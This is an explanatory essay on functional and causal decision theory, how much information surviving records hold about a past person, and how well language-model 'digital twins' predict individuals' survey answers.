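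Soares (2022), in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, replies to Carlsmith that a copy and its original only have to share the part of the mind that makes the decision. He imagines a predictor that can't tell what you would draw on a whiteboard but easily works out that you would take one box. Likewise, two people in a room who notice that they are playing the same simple game may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. Soares prefers to say that the calculation controls both people and that neither controls the other.

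### Whether such agents end up richer

Leslie's narrator has faced Newcomb's problem twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible at the last moment, and the predictor has been right every time. After so many trials it is hard to believe that taking both boxes is the way to get rich. The main argument for FDT is that its followers do better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a decision theory should be judged by its followers' results, and that we would all be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT.

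They add a case in which both older theories do badly. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if you are going to pay $1,000 on arrival. You can't bind yourself to pay, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once you are in the city, paying has no good effects and isn't good news, so you would keep the money if you followed CDT or EDT. The driver detects this and leaves you to die. If you followed FDT, you would pay, so you would get the ride.

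Causal decision theorists reply that the richer people had better options. People who take one box usually choose $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000, while people who take both usually choose $1,000 when they could have had nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people get those options because of what they are going to do. They consider the problem fair because the predictor doesn't respond to how people reason, unlike a mind reader who punishes people for following a particular theory. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, but admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

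The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that people who follow FDT get into better situations on average, but that people who follow CDT do better in any given situation. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you make a single payment of one dollar. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can foresee a refusal. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, since you are already being blackmailed. If he were designing an agent to do well in a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about other people. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin without a new theory.

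MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 to take, and the left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because a simulation of you took the right-hand box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions, and you will never face another predictor. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because if your decision function returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken that box too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that someone who knows exactly what each choice will lead to should choose the better outcome.

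In a reply to MacAskill's post, the researcher Abram Demski compares this objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in the gambler's favor. People disposed to go left save $100 and almost never see a bomb. Soares denies that these people give up a sure gain. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine choosing differently but seeing the same thing, because an accurate predictor would have shown you something else.

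Another commenter asks whether the simulation also saw a bomb. If it didn't, its input differed from yours, and the same function can return "left" for an empty box and "right" for a box with a bomb in it. The conflict arises only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

Much of this dispute is about whether to judge the act or the disposition behind it. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of person who gets a ride out of the desert, and that keeping the $1,000 leaves that person richer on arrival. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as at an impasse. Academic philosophers have also engaged with the theory, and Levinstein and Soares defended it in the Journal of Philosophy in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

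### When two systems compute the same function

Other objections bear more directly on simulated people, because they concern what it takes for a copy to share the original's decision.

Schwarz objects that FDT requires impossible suppositions. If a function returns "burn" for some input, that is a mathematical fact, and supposing that it returns "publish" is like supposing a different answer to 6288 + 1048. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so this supposition would imply every claim, however absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general account of such suppositions, but reply that the difficulty is technical, since people manage to reason about mathematical claims whose truth they don't know. That is a fair reply for someone who hasn't yet decided, but FDT still lacks a rule for working out which other facts change along with the output.

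MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every answer that ours shows without one, and omit it from every answer that ours shows with one. The two calculators give opposite answers if the sign means "negative" there, but the same answers in different notation if it means "positive", and the machinery alone doesn't determine which it means. Demski answers that we need facts about computation anyway, because whether something suffers seems to depend on what it computes. Anyone who expects a simulated diarist to be conscious because the simulation performs the same computations as a brain already assumes that such facts exist.

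MacAskill also points out that a predictor needn't run your algorithm. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would seem to treat that as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. But as predictors get gradually more sophisticated, a tiny change in how one works must at some point switch FDT's recommendation. Demski accepts that FDT may recommend two boxes against a crude predictor. He is less troubled by the switch, since every theory that compares expected values has points where a tiny change affects which option it recommends.

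In another of Schwarz's cases, the other decider is a person in the past. You are deciding whether to have a child. You know that having one would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably never have been born, so it advises you to have one. It does so even though your father's decision is long past and you know what it was, and you end up much worse off than a follower of CDT.

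A commenter replies that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor followed FDT, because somebody must have started the line. Schwarz answers that the link between you and your father doesn't have to be perfect, and that he sees no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here. One commenter under *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that a winning agent would have the child.

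### Copies blind to the choice and copies fitted to it

The AI acts after the diarist, but that alone doesn't rule out a Newcomb problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, noted that the prediction could come at the same time as the choice, "or even afterwards", as long as the chooser doesn't affect it. But the diarist does affect what the AI reads, and the AI of 2100 can usually look up the choice, which a Newcomb predictor has to guess.

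Suppose, though, that the AI builds the copy without knowing the diarist's choice, using only evidence from before the evening of the fire. It lets the copy decide, then rewards or punishes it for what it does. If the diarist had chosen differently, with everything earlier the same, the AI would have built the same copy and treated it the same way. Under CDT, a diarist who is sure of being the original should therefore ignore the copy, but this may not hold under EDT or FDT.

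The values are the same as before, 15 for privacy and 1,000 or −1,000 for the copy's life, but now there is a 1% chance that an AI builds the copy. If the copy makes the same choice as the diarist with probability *a*, whichever choice that is, then under EDT publishing is worth 10 × (2*a* − 1) and burning is worth 15 − 10 × (2*a* − 1). Publishing is better when *a* is above 87.5%. If the AI were certain to build the copy, publishing would be better when *a* is above about 50.4%.

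Keeping the copy blind to the diarist's choice would be difficult. The diaries survive only if the diarist published them, so the AI could infer the choice from whether it has them. It would have to ignore their absence, and it would have to ignore the diaries themselves if they survived, though they may be its best evidence about the diarist's mind. It would also have to ignore a letter from 2030 in which the diarist regrets burning them.

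The reconstruction procedure that Cannell and Turchin describe, by contrast, discards every run that conflicts with the record. The copy is fitted to the choice and always matches it, so the match is not evidence of shared reasoning. If the AI makes 1,000 candidate copies that each decide by tossing a coin, about 500 will burn the diaries. The record shows that the diarist burned them, so the AI deletes the rest. Every remaining copy matches the original, though none shares any of the diarist's reasons. Even if the record contained ten independent yes-or-no choices, about one coin-tosser in 1,024 would match them all.

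A fitted copy is like the scribe in Paris. The copy burns the diaries because the AI read that the diarist burned them. Its act depends on the original's through an ordinary causal path from 2026 to 2100, which CDT already takes into account. Fitting the copy to the diarist's other choices would be harmless, as long as they didn't reveal this one. As with the diarist's emails, the AI could hold some of those choices back to test whether the copy reasons like the original.

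Even a perfect blind copy wouldn't let the AI decide what happened in 2026. If the AI tells the copy to publish, the copy has an input the diarist never had, so its choice no longer reliably shows what the diarist chose. If the AI leaves the inputs alone, the copy does what the diarist did, and the AI finds out what that was. The reward comes after the copy has chosen, so it doesn't change the inputs.

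If the copy computes the diarist's function on the diarist's input, then by deciding in 2100 it settles, in Carlsmith's sense, what the diarist did in 2026. Soares says something similar about two exact copies of himself at different times, provided the later one hasn't yet seen the result. But if the copy decided well, the AI would deserve no credit, because it could neither improve nor prevent the decision.

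One other link is possible, between the AI's decision about how to treat copies and the diarist's forecast of that decision. For this link to matter under EDT, the forecast would have to be at least slightly better than chance, and under FDT it would have to rest on some model of how the AI decides. Even if the link exists, the AI might not gain by acting on it.

### How much fidelity each version needs

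| Version | How good the copy must be |
|---|---|
| EDT | Its choices must match the original's somewhat more often than chance, by a margin that depends on the stakes |
| FDT | It must compute the same decision function, for this choice, on inputs that are the same in every way that matters |
| Carlsmith's whiteboards | It must have the whole of the original's mind and exactly the same inputs |

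Neither EDT nor FDT requires the copy to be conscious. A model of the diarist's behaviour could be enough for EDT, and might be enough for FDT too, since calculators with different designs can compute the same sum. Consciousness matters only because the diarist is unlikely to care how an AI treats something that feels nothing. Inventing a childhood afternoon for the copy needn't matter either, if that afternoon has no bearing on the diaries.

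In practice, FDT probably requires the diarist's copy to be much more detailed than a Newcomb predictor's model of a player. Taking one box can follow from a short calculation that many people share. Whether to burn a diary depends on who appears in it, what the diarist is ashamed of and who might read it, so the decision may involve most of the diarist's mind. The copy must also have encountered the argument about copies and taken it as seriously as the diarist did. Carlsmith, following Demski, warns that the more someone relies on unusual decision theory, the less their choices correlate with those of people who don't.

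Randomness in the brain weakens the link further. Suppose a person in exactly the diarist's state would burn the diaries nine times out of ten, depending on random noise. Two independent runs from that state would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. But if the diarist already knew about this 90% chance, the final choice would give no further evidence about the copy's choice, because the copy would burn the diaries nine times out of ten whether or not the original published them.

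## How much of a past person the record fixes

How closely an AI could copy a past person depends partly on how many different people would fit the surviving records. Turchin gives the example of Alexander I of Russia, who as an emperor left a much larger record than most people. Conspirators killed his father, Paul I, in 1801, and Turchin thinks we will never know whether Alexander took part in the plot. A simulated Alexander who joined it and one who knew nothing about it could then both fit every surviving document, though they would be very different men.

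Information theory offers a way to count the candidates. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Let *H*(*X*) be the number of bits it takes to specify a person, as closely as matters, for an AI that already knows what people are generally like. Let *H*(*R*) be the number of bits in the record. Once the AI has read the record, the number still missing is

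*H*(*X* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*X*) − *H*(*R*).

The two sides are equal only if every bit in the record is about the person. If the record holds fewer bits than it takes to specify the person, many possible people fit it, and a faster computer can't determine which of them is the real one.

Breaking a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another, shows why. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so specifying one takes 88 bits. A letter could carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely, but in English text it carries only about 1.3, according to an estimate quoted in *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*. The difference of 3.4 bits is redundancy, which lets the codebreaker rule out keys that produce gibberish. A message therefore has to be about 88/3.4 = 26 letters long before it usually has only one sensible reading. With a ten-letter message, enough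 computing power could list every sensible reading but couldn't determine which one the sender meant.

Turchin compares working out a mind from its inputs and outputs to breaking a code, because both take so much computing. But a shortage of evidence is a separate problem that would remain even with unlimited computing power.

### Measuring a life, a brain and a diary

Identifying one person among the roughly hundred billion who have ever lived takes only 37 bits of information. A name, a birthplace and a date of birth are usually enough. Describing that person takes far more, and estimates of how much depend on what one measures.

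One approach is to measure behaviour. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses decades of experiments and competitions to estimate how fast people take in or express information. A fast typist produces two words a second, which is 10 bits per second at five letters a word and about one bit a letter. The rate is similar when finger speed doesn't matter. A record holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected it for 5.5 seconds beforehand, and the cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which works out at 12 bits per second. The other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. At 10 bits per second, 80 years of 16-hour days add up to 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits.

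This rate counts only differences that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including unconscious signals would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks convincing. Those signals probably matter little to whether someone burns a diary. The lifetime total may also be too high, since Zheng and Meister think people need the full 10 bits per second only in the most demanding situations.

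Measuring memory gives a smaller figure. The psychologist Thomas Landauer tested how much people retained of texts, pictures and music after delays of minutes to days. His tests often used multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would show up. He found that people stored about two bits per second, whatever the material, and put the total for a lifetime at around 10⁹ bits. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, argues in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that this method is better than counting synapses, because nobody knows how many contribute to what a person can remember.

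Counting synapses gives a much larger number. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) compared the sizes of synapses that joined the same nerve fibre to the same branch of another cell in a rat's brain. These synapses have been through the same activity, so differences in their size show how imprecisely the brain sets the strength of a connection. The differences were so small that a synapse must have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, which is 4.7 bits. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so if human synapses are similar, specifying them all would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

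Describing the exact physical state of a brain would take far more information still. The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* uses a standard formula for the maximum number of bits a system can hold, *S*/(*k* ln 2), where *S* is the system's entropy and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If a 1.4-kilogram brain has the same entropy as that much water, the formula gives about 6 × 10²⁶ bits, nearly all of which describe the random motion of molecules.

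A diary holds little information compared with these figures. A million words contain about five million letters, which at 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter is between 5 and 7.5 million bits, or roughly 10⁷.

| What one wants to specify | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Which of the people who have ever lived someone is | 37 |
| The text of a million-word diary | about 10⁷ |
| What a person remembers, judged from memory tests | about 10⁹ |
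| 80 years of behaviour at 10 bits per second | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| The strength of every synapse | about 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| The exact physical state of the brain | about 6 × 10²⁶ |

### What the gaps mean

Suppose all of Landauer's 10⁹ bits are peculiar to the diarist and worth reproducing. After an AI has read the diary, 990 million bits are still missing, so 2 to the power of 990 million candidates fit, a number with about 298 million digits. Even if the AI made a million plausible copies, it would have practically no chance of including the right one.

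But other people also know much of what a person remembers. The diarist knows tens of thousands of English words, the layout of a town and the plots of famous films, all of which an AI could learn from other sources. The diary would be enough only if at least 99% of the 10⁹ bits were predictable from those sources or too trivial to matter, and nobody has measured the real share.

The synapse count is an even worse guide to how much an AI would need to know. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read directly from the synapses and what a network of neurons can store and safely retrieve. Someone scanning a preserved brain would be in the ideal observer's position. But the diarist's letters and habits come from what the diarist's neurons could retrieve, so they can reveal only part of the wiring.

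Zheng and Meister estimated how much individual information a brain could contain from how much can enter it. The genome supplies at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, and a person who took in 10 bits per second day and night for a century would add about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. The total is about 5 gigabytes. The synapses have room for about 50,000 gigabytes, some ten thousand times more than the brain would need on this estimate.

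Growing up surrounded by vertical stripes reorganised part of the visual cortex in kittens. But it could have taught them only that edges lie within a 40-degree range rather than anywhere in 180 degrees, which is about 2 bits of information (log₂(180/40)). An AI that knew how visual systems develop could reproduce much of such a change from a single fact about the animal's surroundings.

However, this way of counting leaves out chance. A growing brain also varies in ways that neither its genes nor its senses determine, which may help explain why identical twins raised together have different temperaments. Some of this random variation may make no difference to the person, but some may affect how easily they feel ashamed. An AI couldn't recover this variation from DNA or a list of experiences, so it would have to infer it from the diarist's later behaviour.

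A large record can also reveal less than its size suggests. A diary may contain thousands of remarks about the weather, and its author may repeat themselves, get things wrong or lie. An AI could learn more about the decision to burn the diary from ten thousand words about an unhappy friendship than from a million words about train journeys.

These estimates make it very unlikely that a few boxes of papers determine everything their author remembered, but they don't show that reconstruction is impossible. Whether the papers determine the author's character, or how the author would choose in a particular case, depends on how much information it takes to describe those things.

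### Where the missing information goes

As far as physicists know, the basic laws conserve information. If someone burns a page, the exact state of the resulting ash, smoke, heat and light still depends on what was written on the page. In principle, one could calculate backwards from that state to the writing.

In practice, burning a page spreads out the information on it. While the page is intact, a few square centimetres of ink are enough to read a sentence. After the page burns, the same information lies in tiny correlations among a vast number of molecules. A single molecule reveals practically nothing, because it could have come from almost any burning page. As the smoke mixes with the atmosphere, each collision spreads the correlations to another molecule. Measuring most of the molecules accurately isn't nearly enough to recover the sentence, because small errors grow when calculating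 backwards in time, just as they do when calculating forwards.

Some of the information also leaves the Earth as light, and no probe can catch up with it. It could come back only if something already out there reflected it. For example, light from the diarist's fire would reach Earth again in 2100 if it reflected off an object 37 light years away.

The signal would also be too faint. If the fire gave off 10 watts of visible light evenly in all directions for an hour, a mirror as wide as the Earth and 37 light years away would catch about eight photons from it. Even if all eight came back, they couldn't show what was on a single page.

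No one could build a computer large enough to simulate the entire universe, so an AI could not use such a simulation to avoid choosing which traces matter. Lloyd estimates that the universe's matter holds about 10⁹⁰ bits and treats this as a lower bound on what the simulation would need. A computer built from only part of that matter would be too small. The AI therefore has to simplify, so its simulation starts with errors.

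### How a simulated history drifts

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is *δ* and it doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is *δ* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Halving the initial error therefore keeps a prediction accurate for only *d* more days. The Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the smallest distance that physicists usually consider meaningful. If an error of that size doubled once a day, it would reach a metre after about 116 days.

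Weather forecasters limit growing errors by continually feeding new measurements into their models. An AI simulating the past could use dated records in the same way, as Cannell proposed. But the record has to supply corrections as fast as the simulation loses accuracy. If the error in a quantity doubles every day, the simulation loses one bit of information about it a day, so the record has to provide at least one bit a day about that quantity.

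A million-word diary written over 40 years provides about 700 bits a day, enough to keep at most 700 such quantities on track. The diarist's behaviour, at 10 bits per second, produces up to 576,000 bits in a 16-hour day. That figure excludes the weather, the neighbours and everything else that might affect the diarist's mood.

Many errors wouldn't matter. A simulated gust of wind could blow a leaf onto the wrong side of the garden without changing anything the diarist did. But it could also slam a door, wake the diarist at four in the morning and lead to a quarrel at breakfast that isn't in the real diary. Correcting the simulation to match the next diary entry would still leave the copy with the memory of a quarrel that never happened.

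Chaos occasionally helps the AI too, because when a small event has large effects, those effects are evidence of it. If the diarist stopped visiting a cousin in May, the AI has a reason to look for something that went wrong in April. This narrows the possibilities, but a careless remark, an unpaid debt or a forgotten birthday could each have had the same result.

### Whether quantum physics forbids an exact copy

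The obstacle discussed so far is that nobody collected the information in time. Scott Aaronson has suggested that quantum mechanics might also prevent anyone from predicting a person exactly, even if they could study the person's living brain.

His suggestion uses the no-cloning theorem, according to which no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Let *s* be the overlap between two states, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. The laws of quantum mechanics never change the overlap between two isolated systems. But a machine that made a second copy of each state would change the overlap from *s* to *s*². These are equal only if *s* is 0 or 1, so no machine can copy both states if their overlap is in between. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* points out that the theorem follows from the determinism of quantum mechanics,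 the same property that conserves information.

Aaronson then supposes that some human decisions depend on microscopic quantum details, which the brain amplifies. If nobody can copy those details, nobody can build a second brain that is certain to decide the same way. With ordinary quantum randomness, a machine could still give accurate odds on the decision. Aaronson also considers a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which some of the details date from the beginning of the universe and nothing has ever measured them. There might then be no correct odds, which Weatherson, following Frank Knight, calls uncertainty rather than risk.

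The idea is speculative, as Aaronson acknowledges. Its weakest point is its assumption about the brain. According to Scientific American, if the mind is mostly classical, a computer could predict most of a person's decisions without any quantum copying. Similarly, a photocopier can make a readable copy of a page without cloning the quantum state of the ink.

Some evidence suggests that neurons are reliable enough for this. Zheng and Meister report that a single optic nerve fibre can signal what it detects to within a millisecond, and that a single neuron deep in a monkey's brain can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can. They add that some of the apparent noise may be a reliable response to something the experimenters couldn't control, such as an itch on the monkey's head.

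Microscopic noise could still have some influence. A few extra electrical pulses might sway the diarist if they are almost evenly torn between publishing and burning the diaries, but almost certainly not if they have wanted to burn them for years. Aaronson's limit would then affect a small share of decisions, though perhaps including some that people agonise over most.

For the AI of 2100, the limit would matter mainly if someone had preserved the diarist's brain. Letters and photographs contain far too little detail for quantum states to be relevant. The limit matters more for arguments that assume perfect copies, such as the Dr. Evil argument. But if the mind is mostly classical, a copy could have experiences indistinguishable from the original's without matching every particle.

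Aaronson's picture also includes a kind of influence on the past. If the diarist's decision in 2026 depends on details that go back to the early universe and have left no other trace, then making that decision settles, in a sense, what those details were. This doesn't help the AI, because its hardware doesn't contain those details.

### Rebuilding people together

One critic, in an online discussion of such simulations, objects that an AI could not reconstruct people one at a time. The diarist's choices depended on what friends, colleagues and relatives did, and theirs depended on the diarist, so the AI would have to adjust its models of all of them at once. Any change to one model could make the others fit worse. The critic adds that a program fitting ten billion unknowns tends to take a long time and settle on the wrong answer.

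The usual reply, from Turchin, is that one piece of evidence can help to rebuild several people. Suppose the AI doesn't know whether the diarist and a cousin quarrelled in April. If it treated them separately, there would be four combinations, but two are impossible because a quarrel between them must involve both. A single letter that mentions the quarrel settles the question for both of them.

Both points are right, and a calculation shows how much the reply helps. In a hypothetical town of a thousand people, each person has two million unknown bits. Half of these concern things the whole town shared, such as what the market looked like and who was mayor, and the other half are private. An AI that rebuilt each person separately would have to find 2,000 million bits. If it rebuilt them together, it would have to find 1,001 million, because it would need the shared million only once. Rebuilding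 the town as a whole nearly halves the number of bits to find, but doesn't reduce the number of private ones.

Interactions also can't add information to the record. A letter containing 5,000 bits can remove at most 5,000 bits of uncertainty about the town's whole history, however many people it mentions. If the diarist and the cousin never told anyone how they felt about the quarrel, the AI may be able to prove that it happened but be unable to tell which of them regretted it.

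### Three people and their records

An AI would have to guess far more about some people than about others. The table compares the diarist with someone who wrote letters around 1920 and with a peasant in 1300. The amounts of surviving text are invented but plausible. Each word counts as 10 bits, based on the earlier rate of about 10⁷ bits for a million words.

| Person | Surviving text | Bits | Compared with 10⁹ bits of memory |
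|---|---|---|---|
| Diarist in 2026 who publishes | A million-word diary and ten million words of messages | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 11% |
| The same diarist after burning the diary | Ten million words of messages | 10⁸ | 10% |
| Letter writer in 1920 | 500 letters of 300 words each | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 0.15% |
| Peasant in 1300 | Five court entries of 30 words each | 1,500 | 0.00015% |

Burning the diary may destroy the only account the diarist wrote of being ashamed. The diary is a small part of the record, but most of the messages are probably about meeting times and shopping. The AI would still have photographs, recordings, medical files and perhaps a log of everywhere the diarist took a phone. These could show that the diarist stayed home on the evening of the fire, but not what the diarist was thinking.

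People could leave much larger records if they wanted to. Someone who wore a microphone for 50 years and spoke 10,000 words a day would leave about 1.8 × 10⁹ bits of speech, more than Landauer's estimate for everything a person remembers. The recording would miss many memories the person never mentioned and include many remarks they had forgotten, but its size would no longer be an argument against reconstructing them.

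The letter writer of 1920 is a harder case. Five hundred letters are enough to learn someone's opinions, jokes and favourite phrases, but they show the writer only as particular readers saw them. A person may have been cheerful in every letter to their mother and miserable the rest of the time. The surviving letters are also only those that somebody chose to keep. An AI might simulate several different people, some happier than others, who could each convincingly have written them.

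For the peasant, the record might consist of a name, a fine for selling bad ale and the transfer of a strip of land from father to son. Archaeologists could add the layout of the village, and might recover DNA from bones. But if the grave is unmarked, the AI may not know which skeleton is the peasant's. Even the right genome wouldn't show whom the peasant loved or whether they believed the priest. An AI could simulate someone who might have lived in that village, but it would have almost no reason to think that this particular person had lived there.

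Turchin expects uncertainty about the past to grow exponentially the further back one goes. Something like this would happen if documents disappeared at a steady rate. If half were lost every century, for example, about 1% would be left after 700 years. Actual losses are much less regular, because a dry cave can preserve a shopping list for two thousand years and a house fire can destroy a family's papers in an hour.

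AI is also making more of the record readable, as in a papyrus project at the Austrian Academy of Sciences in 2026. In an earlier competition, the Vesuvius Challenge, entrants used machine learning to read passages from a scroll that the eruption of Vesuvius had turned to charcoal nearly two thousand years before. The scroll was too brittle to unroll, so they worked from X-ray scans.

An AI can recover faint ink, but not ink that has left no usable trace. When it fills a hole in a papyrus with the most likely words, it relies on what it has learned from other texts. The words may well be correct, but they add no evidence about what this particular writer wrote there. An AI that later used them to simulate the writer would be treating a guess as evidence.

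### What would settle the question

The missing quantity is *H*(*X* | *R*), the uncertainty about a person that remains after an AI has used all the available evidence. Researchers could estimate part of it with living volunteers. Each volunteer would write and seal a private diary. An AI would then study all the other evidence about the volunteer, such as messages, photographs and friends' recollections, and try to predict the diary's text letter by letter.

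Suppose the AI needs an average of 1.0 bit per letter to encode the volunteer's diary when it knows only what people in general write, and 0.8 after studying the rest of the volunteer's record. The rest of the record would then supply about a fifth of the information in the diary. If the average kept falling as the record grew, a large enough record might capture most of a person. If it levelled off at 0.8, either the record would lack the remaining information or the AI would be too weak to find it. Repeating the test with stronger AIs would help distinguish between these two explanations.

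Another test would have several AIs independently build copies of the volunteer from the same record, and then ask the copies about things the record leaves out. If the copies disagreed, the record would fit more than one person. If they agreed with each other but not with the volunteer, the AIs would probably share a mistaken idea of what people are like. The volunteer should answer the same questions twice, some weeks apart, because a copy can't be expected to match the volunteer's answers more closely than the two sets of answers match each other.

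To find out how much brain detail matters, researchers would need to emulate a scanned brain at several levels of precision and compare each emulation's behaviour with the original's, which nobody can yet do for a human brain. If rounding every synapse to one of four strengths did not change the behaviour, more than half of the 4.7 bits per synapse would be irrelevant.

Results from living volunteers may not hold for the dead, who can't answer questions and mostly left smaller records. But some libraries hold dead authors' private papers that were to stay closed for decades at the authors' request. Before opening such a collection, a library could have an AI predict its contents from the author's published work and other people's letters. Comparing the predictions with the papers would show how much the AI had learned about the author.

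## What present AI reproduces of individuals and past eras

Researchers have already run simpler tests of this kind on living people. They give a language model information about someone, ask it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. They call such a model a digital twin, although it models only the person's behaviour and is not an emulation.

### Two hours of conversation

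Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their lives and their views on society, improvising follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants also filled in questionnaires, including the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were.

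The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it the survey questions, leaving out any that overlapped with the interview. In the first version of the study, from 2024, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source of the predictions | Survey answers matched | Compared with people's own consistency |
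|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| The model, given age, sex and other demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| The model, given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The model, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The scores in the last column look more impressive than they are, because always picking the most popular answer would score 75% without any knowledge of the participant. Still, the interview helps a lot for its 6,500 words. It closes about half of the gap between 75% and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers raises that to about two-thirds.

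In the games, however, the interview and survey answers didn't improve the model's predictions. Its average error was 0.27 when it had only demographic facts and 0.29 when it had the interview and survey answers. People's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed closer than real ones to whatever would earn the most money. In one of the games, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. Burning a diary isn't much like that, but it also means giving something up, and a model that can predict the diarist's opinions may not be able to predict what the diarist does.

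### The mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), mainly from Columbia University, reports the largest test so far. Its participants came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues had built for making digital twins. They had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, spending and background, which took nearly two and a half hours on average and came to about 128,000 characters per person. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's full set of answers, one person at a time.

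They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular news article, apply for a certain job or trust an algorithm to hire people. In all, 1,784 people took part. The researchers had registered the studies and the main ways of scoring them in advance, so they couldn't choose a flattering measure afterwards.

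The two main scores were accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's length. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who answered a question higher than others did also had twins that answered higher than other twins. It is 1 if the two sets of answers line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

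| What GPT-4.1 had to work from | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers scored 0.629 for accuracy, so the twins' 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. When participants in the earlier Twin-2K-500 survey answered some of its questions a second time, their answers matched their first ones with an accuracy of 0.817. That figure only roughly indicates what a perfect twin could have scored in the mega-study, because people there answered each new question only once.

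Using the full set of answers instead of 14 demographic facts improved accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be chance. It raised the correlation by about a third, to 0.197, but the twins' answers still account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04). Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

The twins also differed from the people they modeled in consistent ways. Their answers showed more trust, more knowledge and less concern about online advertising, and gave lower figures for time spent on Netflix and TikTok. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. A future AI with the same bias would be least accurate for the people about whom the least is recorded.

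### Why accuracy and correlation diverge

Suppose three people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and two sets of twins try to match them.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Cautious twins | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.889 | none |
| Exaggerating twins | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0.778 | 1 |

The cautious twins are more accurate than the exaggerating twins, but their answers don't distinguish Ann from Cal. The exaggerating twins' answers put all three people in the right order. Most people's answers to most questions are near the average, so a twin can score well on accuracy by giving the average answer, without using any information about the person.

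Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how much of the twins' success comes from this. For 133 of the mega-study's questions, they used the average of other people's answers to predict each person's answer. These predictions scored 76.9 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 75.8 for the twins. The average also beat the language model in the three other datasets they examined.

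The twins' answers did reflect something about individuals. Each twin's differences from the average were weakly linked to its own person's differences, and this link almost vanished when Ahn and colleagues matched each twin with a different person.

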